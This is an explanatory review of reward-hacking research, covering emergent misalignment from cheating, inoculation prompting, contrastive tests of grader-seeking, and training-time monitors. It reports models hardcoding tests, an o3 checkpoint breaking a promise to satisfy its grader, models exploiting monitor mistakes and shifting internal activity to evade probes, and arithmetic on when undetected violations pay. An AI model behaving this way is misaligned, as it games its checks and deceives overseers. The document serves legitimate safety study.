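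The two models' behavior barely changed outside tasks with an obvious score. Both scored close to zero on the six misconduct tests from Anthropic's study, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor in one test, as it had before training. The researchers concluded that the models had learned a set of tricks and some inclination to use them, rather than a bad character or a general drive for reward.

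The researchers also tried to give the models a bad character. Partway through training, they added a prompt that condemned cheating in extreme terms, expecting that a model rewarded for defying it might come to see itself as bad. Cheating dipped briefly and then recovered. The models never mentioned the prompt in the transcripts the researchers read, and their conduct elsewhere stayed the same.

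### Which differences could explain the results

The fourth experiment in this comparison produced a clearer effect. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems whose tests contained wrong answers, with a prompt describing the exploits. Misconduct rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. However, their measure is broader than the others, because eight of its ten parts come from an automated auditor that also marks a model down for merely disappointing behavior.

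| Starting model | How it learned about exploits | Training tasks | Misconduct elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model | Documents or prompt | Anthropic's coding environments | Strong and consistent |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Prompt | 103 problems with wrong tests | Clear, on a broad measure |
| Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Documents or prompt | Competitive programming with three exploits | Present but uneven |
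| Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b | Its own exploration | Many environments and exploits | Almost none |

All four experiments used reinforcement learning, so the training method can't be the whole explanation, but it may still affect how easily misconduct appears. When the Redwood researchers finetuned Kimi and GPT-OSS on examples like Betley and colleagues', both became broadly misaligned. Both models are therefore capable of emergent misalignment, but the reinforcement learning didn't produce it. Perhaps imitating another model's replies requires a change of character, while reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what the model already does.

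The starting model probably also matters. When Golechha and colleagues finetuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, misconduct rose by only about 4 percentage points on their combined score. If the most reliable known method has so little effect on this model, a weak result from reinforcement learning is unsurprising. They suggest that open models may associate cheating less strongly with being bad, or have a weaker sense of who "I" refers to, so that "I did a bad thing" doesn't become "I am bad".

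A more interesting difference is what the models knew about cheating beforehand. In the three experiments that found some broad misconduct, documents or a prompt had described the exploits as a type of behaviour. The Redwood models found exploits that worked without being given such a description. A description might tie many separate tricks to a single concept, which the model already associates with untrustworthy AI. Documents aren't necessary for this, since prompts were enough in the other experiments. The prompt that condemned cheating is evidence against the idea, but the researchers added it only after the models had learned to cheat, so the models may have ignored it.

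The effect of a wider range of tasks is less clear. Golechha and colleagues expected more varied exploits to produce more misconduct, because a model can memorize three exploits but needs a general tendency to cheat in order to find hundreds. Redwood's environments were more varied but produced less misconduct. A varied set may teach many separate skills, or, as the Redwood researchers acknowledge, the training may have been too short or too weak for a general tendency to form.

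The experiments differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. A better test would give half the copies of a model documents that describe cheating, then train all the copies in Redwood's environments. If only the copies given the documents misbehaved elsewhere, the documents would be the likely cause. Without such a test, it would be a mistake to assume that learning to cheat automatically leads to broad misconduct.

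### Inoculation prompting

If the interpretation of cheating matters, developers might limit the damage by changing the interpretation and leaving the reward alone. In inoculation prompting, they attempt this with training data that teaches something useful along with something unwanted. They add an instruction to each prompt to produce the unwanted behaviour, train the model on the same replies as before, and leave the instruction out when people use the model.

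*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method with supervised finetuning in four settings. In the coding setting, every solution in one dataset returned the expected answer to a visible test without solving the problem. The researchers added instructions such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case".

| Training data | Unwanted lesson | Result of inoculation | Correlation |
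|---|---|---|---:|
| Coding solutions | Hardcode the test's answer | Less cheating and more correct solutions | 0.57 |
| Restaurant reviews | Reviews that mention ambience are positive | Recovered most of the lost accuracy with the best prompt | 0.90 |
| Maths questions in which the user is always right | Agree with the user | Less agreement with wrong answers, usually with slightly lower accuracy | 0.57 |
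| Persuasive but abusive Reddit replies | Be abusive | Less abuse with four of five prompts | 0.69 |

The last column compares how strongly each prompt produced the unwanted behaviour before training with how well it later stopped the model from learning that behaviour. The coding figure is for Mixtral, one of the two main models. The other, Qwen 2, became better at solving problems after training with two of the four inoculation prompts, even though every training example was a cheat. It could still learn from those examples to follow instructions and write valid code.

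Changing one word of the prompt can matter a lot. In the maths setting, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Preventing sycophancy also doesn't automatically teach a model to correct the user. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* also reports that, on a rebuilt version of this task, inoculated models rarely went on to correct the user and give the right answer.

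In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies while given the instruction. In Anthropic's study, training this way reduced misconduct elsewhere by 75% to 90%, and the company has begun using the method to train Claude. Jose and Stastny used prompts such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Their models still learned to cheat, but scored about the same for misconduct as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit, and inoculated models had some of the highest rates of misconduct in their study.

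### Does the meaning of the behaviour matter?

When inoculation works in reinforcement learning, it changes the model's conduct elsewhere but leaves the reward and the cheating much the same. Betley and colleagues' control, in which users asked for the insecure code, showed a similar pattern. Either result is hard to explain by rewarded actions alone. One natural explanation is that a model learns something about the assistant it is playing. Cheating fits an untrustworthy assistant if it goes against the developer's wishes, but an obedient one if it was requested.

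Anthropic's results with the opposite instruction support this, since telling the model not to cheat delayed the cheating but led to more misconduct once it started. Jose (2026), in *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, tried similar instructions in supervised finetuning and couldn't reproduce the effect. A harsher version, which said only dangerously misaligned AIs would cheat like this, seemed to reduce misconduct slightly. He suspects the models didn't believe it.

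But permission can't fully explain the effect, because a prompt can work without making the behaviour acceptable. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, cheating and odd tastes by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data. In a discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the project said the original idea was to make the instructions agree with the rewarded behaviour. The researcher had come to think that the prompt instead makes the model's behaviour worse than the behaviour in the training data, which removes the pressure to strengthen a cheating persona.

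#### Less left to learn

A simpler explanation is that the instruction leaves the model less to learn. Suppose a model cheats with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is its preference for cheating. If it cheats 5% of the time under a normal prompt, θ must rise by about 7.5 for it to cheat 99% of the time. If an instruction has already raised the rate to 90%, θ needs to rise by only 2.4. Training then changes θ much less, so a smaller change remains when the instruction is removed. These numbers are invented, but the explanation fits the correlations Wichers and colleagues found.

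Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters Improve Upon Inoculation Prompting*, get a similar effect without an instruction. They train a small add-on to the network to show the unwanted trait, attach it while a second add-on learns the task, and then discard the first. Nothing tells the model that the trait is acceptable, so permission does not easily explain this result. However, some prompts protected Qwen 2 even though they hadn't made it cheat at all before training. Wichers and colleagues think this happened because Qwen 2 was a base model that didn't yet follow instructions well.

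#### Behaviour tied to a prompt

The model might also learn the bad behaviour in full but show it only when the training prompt is present. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this conditionalization and point out that any fixed prompt could cause it. They found that irrelevant prompts sometimes suppressed traits too. On the School of Reward Hacks data, training with one ordinary system prompt and testing with another substantially reduced emergent misalignment. The inoculation prompt lost most of its benefit when they used many rephrasings of it so that the model couldn't depend on one wording.

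Other evidence suggests that the prompt's content also matters. Tan and colleagues tested a placebo prompt that closely resembled a working one but didn't mention flawed code, and it gave no protection against emergent misalignment. In another experiment, they taught a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish, then trained it on Spanish text in capital letters. The prompt "You are Bob" prevented the model from picking up Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did, because of what the model had learned about Bob. The effect was weaker in a similar experiment with "Alice", who wrote in capitals.

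*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation prompts cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less, and that prompts describing the trait worked better than placebos. Some of the protection remained when the inoculation prompt was present during testing. If the model had only tied its bad behaviour to the prompt, bringing the prompt back should have fully restored that behaviour.

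Even so, inoculation often leaves triggers behind. Tan and colleagues inoculated a model against insecure code, but telling it "You write secure code", the opposite of what the training data showed, could bring back broad misconduct. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers with an inoculation prompt. When they tested it with the same prompt, 21.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training replies, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. This difference may be one reason inoculation works better in reinforcement learning, where a model always learns from its own replies.

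*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a related method that marks unsafe training contexts with an invented word. Prompts that negated the word often still triggered misconduct. The models had learned to respond to the word more than to the meaning of the sentence.

The training method also seems to affect how specific the instruction must be. *Alex Mallen's Shortform* notes that general instructions work well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while supervised finetuning needs quite specific ones. Jose found that simple prompts failed on subtler, more realistic examples of cheating. He prevented the misconduct only with a long prompt based on the one he had used to generate the examples. In reinforcement learning, the model chooses its own way to cheat after reading the instruction, so the instruction is more likely to fit whatever it does.

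#### Approving of cheating in advance

If a model's general opinion of cheating determined what it learned, developers could change that opinion before training and wouldn't need a special prompt. Jose and Stastny tried this on Llama 3.3 70B with about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. Afterwards the model spoke well of cheating, defended it in debates and approved of its own cheating solutions.

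After the model had read the documents, the researchers trained it to cheat, and it became more misaligned than models that had never read them. Misconduct scores in individual runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. The documents had already raised the score somewhat before any cheating, mainly on one test, but the difference remained when the researchers left that test out.

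In another case, documents did shape later learning. Jose and Stastny trained models on documents about reward hackers who judge actions by their consequences, and these models gave more consequentialist answers to moral questions after learning to cheat. Learning to cheat had no such effect on a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. The researchers think it is easier to add a new association than to break an old one, such as a link between cheating and bad character formed in pretraining. They tested only one model and one set of coding problems, and a larger or more specific set of documents might work better. In their experiment, though, the model's approval of cheating poorly predicted what it would learn from being rewarded for it.

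## Testing whether a model follows its grader or its developer

Beigi and colleagues changed their coding model's rewards without telling it. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues published a test of reward-seeking that instead changes what a model believes about its grader. They used synthetic document finetuning, the technique that gave Claude 3.5 Haiku its beliefs about reward models, to teach two copies of a model opposite claims about their grader's preferences.

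Putting the claim about the grader in the prompt would be easier, but capable models often suspect a trick. GPT-5.5, for example, assumed one such prompt was a test and wrote code in the style users wanted rather than the grader's. Other models follow the grader in the prompt. When asked for a random odd number, a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 noticed stray metadata about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and it answered 4.

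### Why one taught belief is not enough

Suppose the documents describe only the grader and claim that it rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, over longer for-loops that do the same job. If the model then writes more comprehensions, it may be seeking the grader's approval, but it may also have inferred that users like them, which Højmark and colleagues call belief transfer. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds a third possibility, that training on thousands of documents about comprehensions makes them more salient to the model.

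The group's early experiments showed belief transfer. The researchers trained each model to please one party, then used documents to teach it a single belief. The models' coding style shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favored comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law and started writing comprehensions.

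The final method therefore sets two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer for-loops, and the other copy learns the reverse. The measure is

gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the users prefer them

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. If the model followed the users instead, the rates might be 30% and 80%, a gap of −50 points. If its use of comprehensions didn't depend on anyone's preferences, both copies might use them 80% of the time, and the gap would be zero.

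Percentage points understate changes near 0% and 100%, where a rate has little room to change, so for most comparisons the researchers convert each rate to log-odds, the logarithm of rate / (1 − rate), before subtracting. The 50-point gap becomes 2.2 in log-odds. A rise from 46% to 54% becomes 0.3, while a rise from 90% to 98%, also 8 points, becomes 1.7.

Some simple algebra helps to show what the gap measures. Let b be the model's ordinary leaning towards comprehensions in log-odds, g the pull of the grader's preference and u the pull of the users'. If these add up, the first copy's log-odds are b + g − u and the second's are b − g + u, so

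gap = 2(g − u)

The model's own taste and any general boost from reading about comprehensions cancel out in the gap. The gap shows which party has more influence, but it is a poor measure of how much either has. A gap of zero, for example, could come from a model that ignores both parties or from one that gives them equal weight.

### Checks on models with known dispositions

Nobody knows in advance whom an ordinary model follows, so Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models for which they did know. They trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they put the model in a workspace full of conflicting preferences, told it to act for one party and kept the attempts in which it did. They then rewrote the reasoning in those attempts so that pleasing that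 party looked like the model's own goal, and finetuned the model on the rewritten attempts.

On short Python problems, all three models favoured the party they were trained to please. The model trained to please the grader, for example, favoured it over the users by 81 points on comprehensions. The method did less well on three other sets of coding tasks, where the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average.

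The researchers attribute this to the model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and separate tests had shown that the user-pleasing version had learned its role least well. That version had also moved towards the users compared with the original. The defence is reasonable, but it means that a gap's sign can mislead. Comparing two versions of a model is safer, because if the documents about the grader happen to be more convincing, they should inflate both gaps.

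The second check used models that other people had trained. Redwood Research supplied versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues applied the same documents to these and to the originals. The table shows the gap in the grader's favour on comprehensions, in percentage points:

| Model | Opposing party | Original | Reward hacker |
|---|---|---:|---:|
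| gpt-oss-120b | Users | 29 | 83 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Average of users, leadership and EU law | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Users | 0 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Average of users, leadership and EU law | 2 | 15 |

Redwood independently had the impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly than Kimi, and that gpt-oss-120b reasoned more openly about reward. The gaps are consistent with this. They also generally rose on the other coding tasks, and the main exception was Kimi on a task about keeping promises.

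The documents never mentioned the exploits that these models had learned, so Højmark and colleagues suggest that the models had acquired a broad tendency to satisfy the grader. The Redwood researchers, by contrast, saw a set of tricks and some inclination to use them, rather than a general drive for reward. Both findings can be right. A model gives up nothing by switching to the coding style a grader rewards, and a short Python problem looks much like the tasks on which it learned to please graders. The same model may show no such tendency in an ordinary conversation.

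### A growing gap during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. The run focused on capabilities, and the checkpoints had received no safety training.

The researchers compared four parties: the grader, users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation that they expected to matter little. They used three style choices, including whether to use single or double quotation marks and whether a program should handle errors gracefully or stop at once. Combining six pairs of parties, three choices and two directions gave 36 finetuned copies of each checkpoint, 144 in all. Each copy then worked through 14 sets of coding tasks.

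The average gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first for all three pairs that included the grader. For the other three pairs, it stayed flat or changed comparatively little. The rise was clearest on the short Python problems and the promise-keeping task. It was smaller on a set of moral dilemmas and a set of programming exercises in a more realistic setting, where the gap may not have risen at all for some pairs.

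Højmark and colleagues argue in a post about the study that if the documents had simply made later checkpoints more likely to follow any authority, all six gaps would have risen. This doesn't quite rule out a general change. Suppose the grader's pull is 0.6 and the users' and leadership's pulls are both 0.4. The gap between grader and users is 0.4, and the gap between users and leadership is zero. If later checkpoints absorb documents twice as well, every pull doubles. The first gap rises to 0.8 and the second stays at zero, which looks like growing loyalty to the grader even though the pulls are in the same proportion as before.

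Højmark and colleagues examined whether the rise occurred because later checkpoints were better at absorbing the documents, or because they reasoned for longer and so had more chance to remember them. They concluded that neither these nor several other explanations adequately accounted for it. That analysis matters more to their case than the flat lines on the other three pairs.

The researchers also calculate a probability of 1.000 that the average gap rose on each pair involving the grader. This probability accounts for chance variation in the programs the copies wrote, but not for variation between training runs. All this evidence comes from one training run of one model family.

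### When honesty depends on the grader

A preference for single quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment, this time testing honesty. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and leaders who demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

In the promise-keeping task, a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a particular file-editing tool, which it needs to finish its coding assignment. The table shows how often the model broke its promise to complete the task:

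| Checkpoint | Grader wants completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it had read any documents, so learning that the leadership demanded honesty had hardly improved its conduct. Yet it almost stopped breaking promises when it learned that the grader wanted honesty. One explanation is that it already assumed its grader cared about finished tasks, as training on automatic tests would naturally teach it.

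The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after reading either set of documents. The researchers suspect that reading about honesty and promises made both more salient, whichever party was supposed to value them. Comparing the two copies is therefore more informative than measuring either copy's change from its starting rate.

The same copies also took a test in which the model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one. But both tests resemble the situations in the documents, and a model might not apply the same beliefs to a less similar temptation.

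In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled reading that the leadership treated a broken commitment as a failure even if the task got done. It considered giving up honestly, but reasoned that the unit tests would then fail, and concluded that this couldn't be an environment that rewarded honesty. It then made the promise and broke it. This is a much clearer case of reward-seeking than a shift in coding style, because the model recognized that the grader would reward something the leadership considered a failure, and it acted to satisfy the grader.

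These results show what capability training had produced by the late checkpoint. They don't describe the released o3, which received safety training after this stage. Ordinary tests can't easily show whether safety training removes such a tendency or hides it.

### The attempt to replicate it with Olmo 3

Outsiders can't rerun the experiment on o3's checkpoints, but they can run it on Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2 with published checkpoints from before and after its RLVR stage. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a project for the AI safety training course ARENA 9.0, applied the contrastive method to Olmo 3 and did not replicate the effect.

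| | o3 study | Olmo replication |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Unreleased checkpoints of a frontier model | Open model with documented training |
| Comparison | Four checkpoints during one reinforcement learning run | Before and after the RLVR stage |
| Finetuning on documents | All the model's parameters | Adapters, small sets of added parameters |
| Result | Gap in the grader's favour grew | No such effect |

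The use of adapters probably doesn't explain the difference by itself. Højmark and colleagues also used them for gpt-oss-120b, and found large gaps.

The amount of reinforcement learning is a better candidate. Olmo 3 had a modest enough amount that Ai2 could later add substantially more. Ai2's paper *Olmo 3* reports that the follow-up model, Olmo 3.1, came from extending the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's run by 21 days on 224 processors. OpenAI has published far less about o3's training, but a flagship reasoning model almost certainly went through much more reinforcement learning. If a tendency to follow the grader appears only late in a long run, Olmo may not have trained long enough to develop it. The early o3 checkpoint also showed only a small gap on the honesty tests.

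*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* (2026) reports that Olmo's explicit mentions of being evaluated roughly doubled between versions 3 and 3.1, which differ only in those three extra weeks of RLVR. These mentions were almost absent in pretraining, at about 1%. Supervised finetuning increased them, training on pairs of better and worse replies sharply reduced them, and RLVR raised them again.

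A model can recognize a test and still do what its user wants, so noticing an evaluation isn't the same as reward-seeking. But a model needs some idea of its grader before it can act on that idea, so Olmo 3.1 would be a natural model to use in repeating the experiment. The earlier collapse also suggests that the training stages before RLVR could matter as much as the length of RLVR itself.

The procedure could also have failed. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before getting reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the set-up is poor. In their early experiments, models answered direct questions about the documents correctly but often didn't use the information in later tasks. The researchers changed the recipe to make the beliefs more salient, but models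 still rarely recalled them in some environments. If Olmo learned the claims about its grader but didn't think of them while coding, its gap would be near zero whatever its dispositions.

A positive control would help separate these explanations. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute have already trained Olmo 3 models that cheat on coding tests. If the same documents produced a larger gap in one of those models than in the original, as they did with Redwood's gpt-oss-120b, that would be evidence that the method works on Olmo, and would make the null result for ordinary RLVR much more convincing. If the gap stayed at zero, either the documents weren't working or that model cheated without regard to its grader.

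Olmo isn't the only model that showed little sign of the effect. Before Redwood trained it to cheat, Kimi K2.5 had an average gap of only 2 points, though it is a capable model that had already been through reinforcement learning. Its result is hard to interpret because the documents described graders and leaders at OpenAI, while Kimi was developed by a Chinese company. Still, the two cases are a reason not to treat o3 as typical.

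The o3 study supports the claim that during one long run without safety training, a model became more inclined to side with its grader on coding tasks and two tests of honesty. The replication doesn't refute this, but it supports the claim that a stage of RLVR doesn't always produce a change this method can detect. It would also count against the broader claim that training on checkable rewards reliably makes models reward-seekers, but so far it is a single course project on one model family. Its code, documents and outputs are public, so other researchers can look for mistakes or try a longer run.

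### Signs of reward-seeking in released models

Nobody has published the same contrastive test for the latest commercial models, but there is some indirect evidence. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Fable 5, quoted in a reader's comment on Højmark and colleagues' post, describes what happened when researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of its grader. The changes were mostly superficial. The model showed fewer of certain habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and it didn't become markedly more misaligned.

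Most of the time, Fable 5's awareness of its grader seemed to be a passive belief that something would check its work, though in some cases it appeared to act deliberately to satisfy the grader. The representation was also less active in ordinary use than in the relevant training environments. According to the post, the snapshots Anthropic examined differed somewhat from the released model. The evidence is consistent with the o3 study's results on style, but includes nothing comparable to its results on honesty.

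The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 involved more serious conduct. In August, METR concluded that the main motive of OpenAI's agents seemed to be learning how their evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers. This makes Meinke's reading, that the agents were pursuing high scores, more plausible than the explanation that they were just in the habit of getting past obstacles. But this inference rests on a single episode, and a contrastive test would also need to show that agents with different beliefs about the scoring would have acted differently.

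In a November 2026 test, telling Claude Fable 5.2 in the prompt that it was in a benchmark reduced its rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

Fable 5.2 may have expected a benchmark to penalize cheating and adjusted its behavior to suit its grader. But the line could also have made clear that the people running the test wanted honest work, since a benchmark result is worthless if the model cheats. A model that cared only about their wishes would then cheat less too. Belief transfer has the same ambiguity. To remove it, researchers would have to create a case where the two motives lead to different behavior. For example, they could teach the model that a benchmark's grader rewards any passing answer while its developers want honest work.

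This result is tentative because the test used only one environment, and the fall might not appear in others. If it does, it will complicate comparisons between models. Fable 5.2 cheated 46 percentage points less than Fable 5.1 with the benchmark line, but 23 points less without it. Both figures show an improvement, but developers who tested the models only in settings that were obviously benchmarks would measure an improvement twice as large as they would find without the line.

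## How different feedback changes what is learned

When a model cheats or sides with its grader, its developers can change the feedback as well as the task. They can score the model's steps instead of its result, penalize cheating, leave examples of cheating out of training, or control which parameters those examples update.

### Scoring the result or the steps

Suppose a model makes two sign errors in a maths solution and they cancel out. Outcome feedback scores only the final answer, so the solution gets full marks and both errors become more likely. Process feedback scores each step, so it can discourage the errors even though the answer is right.

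Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, compared feedback on each reasoning step (process) with feedback on the final answer alone (outcome), using school maths problems. The two led to similar numbers of wrong answers, and outcome feedback needed less labelling. But correct reasoning required either process feedback or a reward model that imitated it. With the best combination of methods, 3.4% of the solutions that reached the right answer contained faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% in the best earlier work.

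A year later, process feedback seemed better for getting correct answers too. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder problems and trained one reward model on about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps and another on outcomes. When used to choose one solution from many, the step-trained model picked a correct solution for 78% of problems and the outcome-trained model for 72%. The researchers used the reward models only to choose between solutions, so they didn't test what would happen if a policy learned to raise the scores.

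For maths and code, outcome feedback has since become the usual choice, in the form of RLVR. *DeepSeekMath* had reported somewhat better results from scoring steps, but the same company's 2025 report on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 listed step-scoring reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. Steps were hard to define and to check for correctness. A step score is also a proxy that has to withstand optimization like any other, and the policy could exploit the reward model's mistakes.

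Scoring a model's written reasoning can also make that reasoning less revealing. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) cites earlier work in which penalizing reasoning that revealed cheating had this effect and did not stop the cheating. Process feedback therefore improves reasoning only if the grader can tell a sound step from one that merely looks sound.

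### Approval that ignores later results

Even when each step has its own score, reinforcement learning normally gives a step credit for rewards that come later. A model can therefore learn to set up a trick in one step that earns reward in another. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), a method from Google DeepMind, removes that incentive by rewarding each step only for an overseer's approval. The overseer looks ahead and judges whether the step seems wise.

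For example, suppose a model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns 1 point if the program passes. It passes 90% of the time with easy tests and 40% with thorough ones. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the expected reward is 0.9 for writing easy tests and 0.4 for writing thorough ones, so training favours easy tests. Under MONA, the overseer might give the easy tests 0.2 and the thorough ones 0.8. The program's later success doesn't affect the reward for writing the tests, so training favours thorough tests.

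These numbers are invented, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) used a similar task in *MONA*. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught a language model to write tests that were too easy, and training with MONA avoided this.

MONA prevents only tricks that take several steps. A model can still flatter or mislead the overseer within a single step, and it can't learn a good plan whose value the overseer fails to foresee. Users gave the ratings used in the GPT-4o update before they knew how the advice had turned out. MONA also leaves out later results, deliberately, so it needs an overseer who predicts consequences better than those users did.

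### Penalizing cheating or leaving it out

Developers rarely find every flaw in a grader, so they may add a monitor to detect cheating during training. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark from December 2025, compared two ways of using such a monitor. A penalty lowers the reward of a flagged attempt, while screening excludes the attempt from the training update.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medium and hard programming problems. It earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for correct formatting, but it could also pass by writing its own version of the function that ran the tests. Before training, it tried this in 0.09% of attempts. Without a monitor, the model discovered the trick in every run within about 100 steps, and the trained models cheated 79% of the time.

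The benchmark included a monitor that was always right and copies of it with some verdicts flipped at random. It also included two realistic monitors: a probe on the model's internal activity and a judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) that read the code. The penalty was 3 points, and each combination had three runs.

| Monitor | Cheating with a penalty | Cheating with screening | Programming performance |
|---|---|---|---|
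| Always right | About 0% | 0.9% | Better than after training without the flaw |
| Right 90% or 70% of the time | 15% on average at 90% accuracy, from one bad run | Generally more than with a penalty | Lower, especially with a penalty |
| Probe | 0% | One run in three learned to cheat | Better than with the judge |
| Judge | Mostly suppressed | Two runs in three learned to cheat | Clearly reduced |

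The GRPO formula helps explain why penalties suppressed cheating better than screening did. A cheating program that loses 3 points is left with 0.5, the same as an honest failure. If one program in a group of eight is correct and the other seven get 0.5, each of the seven has an advantage of −0.38, so the update makes cheating less likely. Screening only stops the update from making cheating more likely.

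But a penalty does more damage than screening when the monitor wrongly flags an honest program, because it discourages whatever that program did. At the same monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems.

Surprisingly, some cheating still appeared when a perfect monitor removed every example of it, apparently because the model sometimes wrote its own test function alongside a correct solution. The monitor classified these programs as honest, so training continued to reinforce the habit of replacing the tests. Nobody has explained why models trained with a perfect monitor became better programmers than models trained without the flaw.

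### When breaking a rule pays

In economics, the standard account of deterrence goes back to Gary Becker's work in 1968. Breaking a rule pays when

gain > probability of detection × penalty

If breaking the rule gains 1 and being detected incurs a penalty of 5, breaking it has a higher expected reward than obeying it whenever the chance of detection is below 20%. At 10%, the expected penalty is 0.5, so breaking the rule yields 0.5 more than obeying it. At 30%, the expected penalty is 1.5, so breaking the rule yields 0.5 less.

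False alarms raise the share of violations the monitor must catch, because they penalize honest attempts too. If the monitor wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts, it must catch 25% of violations. A penalty of 20 points would lower that share to 10%, but honest attempts would then lose an average of 1 point each, as much as the violation gains.

This arithmetic explains the bad run with the 90% accurate monitor. Compared with an honest failure, a successful cheat gained 3 points and had an expected penalty of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so cheating scored higher on average than failing. A penalty of 4 would have reversed this. Even with the original penalty, and after allowing for false alarms, honest work would score higher than cheating if the model succeeded more than 20% of the time.

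*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) applies this kind of analysis to agents that earn rewards for completing a mission and penalties when an imperfect monitor catches a safety violation. If violations raise the expected reward, training can favour treating safety rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what the developers want. It can also favour reasoning that justifies such violations, even if nobody scores the reasoning. More training may make things worse by making the agent better at avoiding detection. In the example above, a fall in detection from 30% to 15% is enough for a violation to raise the expected reward instead of lowering it.

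Models don't always respond to an incentive. Most of the models that Khalifa and colleagues trained directly on the arithmetic puzzle never learned to cheat, although cheating would have been rewarded. Even so, penalizing violations whenever a monitor finds them doesn't necessarily make obedience the best policy.

Developers can set penalties as high as they like. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, conclude that with high enough penalties, even rare audits can deter violations, provided that the evidence survives and the agent can't learn in advance when the audits will happen. If an agent can erase the evidence, developers have to make concealment harder or reduce the gain from violations, for example by giving credit for stopping. With stronger auditing, the violations that still occur are also better hidden.

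### Monitors that stop working during training

In a follow-up to the benchmark, Wong and colleagues ran each setting ten times and trained for up to 400 steps, twice as many as before. This time, ordinary penalties from a probe or a judge mostly failed to prevent cheating.

The probe's earlier success probably depended on its training data. In the first benchmark, the researchers trained it on examples of cheating on the same kind of coding problem. In the follow-up, the standard probe learned from other kinds of data, but when Wong and colleagues trained a probe on cheating from this coding task, it worked well again. Developers can train a probe this way only for a kind of cheating they have already seen.

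A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted its usefulness. Monitors that made random mistakes worked as well as or better than real monitors of similar or higher accuracy, because a model can't learn to exploit mistakes that follow no pattern. Real monitors make predictable mistakes, which the models learned to exploit. When the penalty came from a probe, the models later also changed their internal activity in ways that lowered the probe's score.

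Adding a second monitor may not solve the problem. In runs where the main judge's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three judges not used in training also fell, by 30% to 34%. More capable judges held up better. Models trained with the strongest judge solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with the standard judge.

The first benchmark favoured penalties over screening, but in the follow-up Wong and colleagues recommend screening when the monitor is a probe. With screening, the model showed no sign of changing its internal activity to evade the probe, though it could still exploit the probe's existing mistakes. Very strong penalties caused a different failure, in which models gave almost only wrong answers. This happened in 40% of runs with the heaviest penalty proportional to the monitor's score.

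Easier problems reduced cheating even without a monitor. All unmonitored runs learned to cheat when the model could initially solve 20% of the training problems, but only 60% did when it could initially solve 49%. A likely reason is that the model had more honest successes for training to reinforce before it discovered how to cheat. Penalties can't explain the difference, because there were none and a successful cheat always earned full reward.

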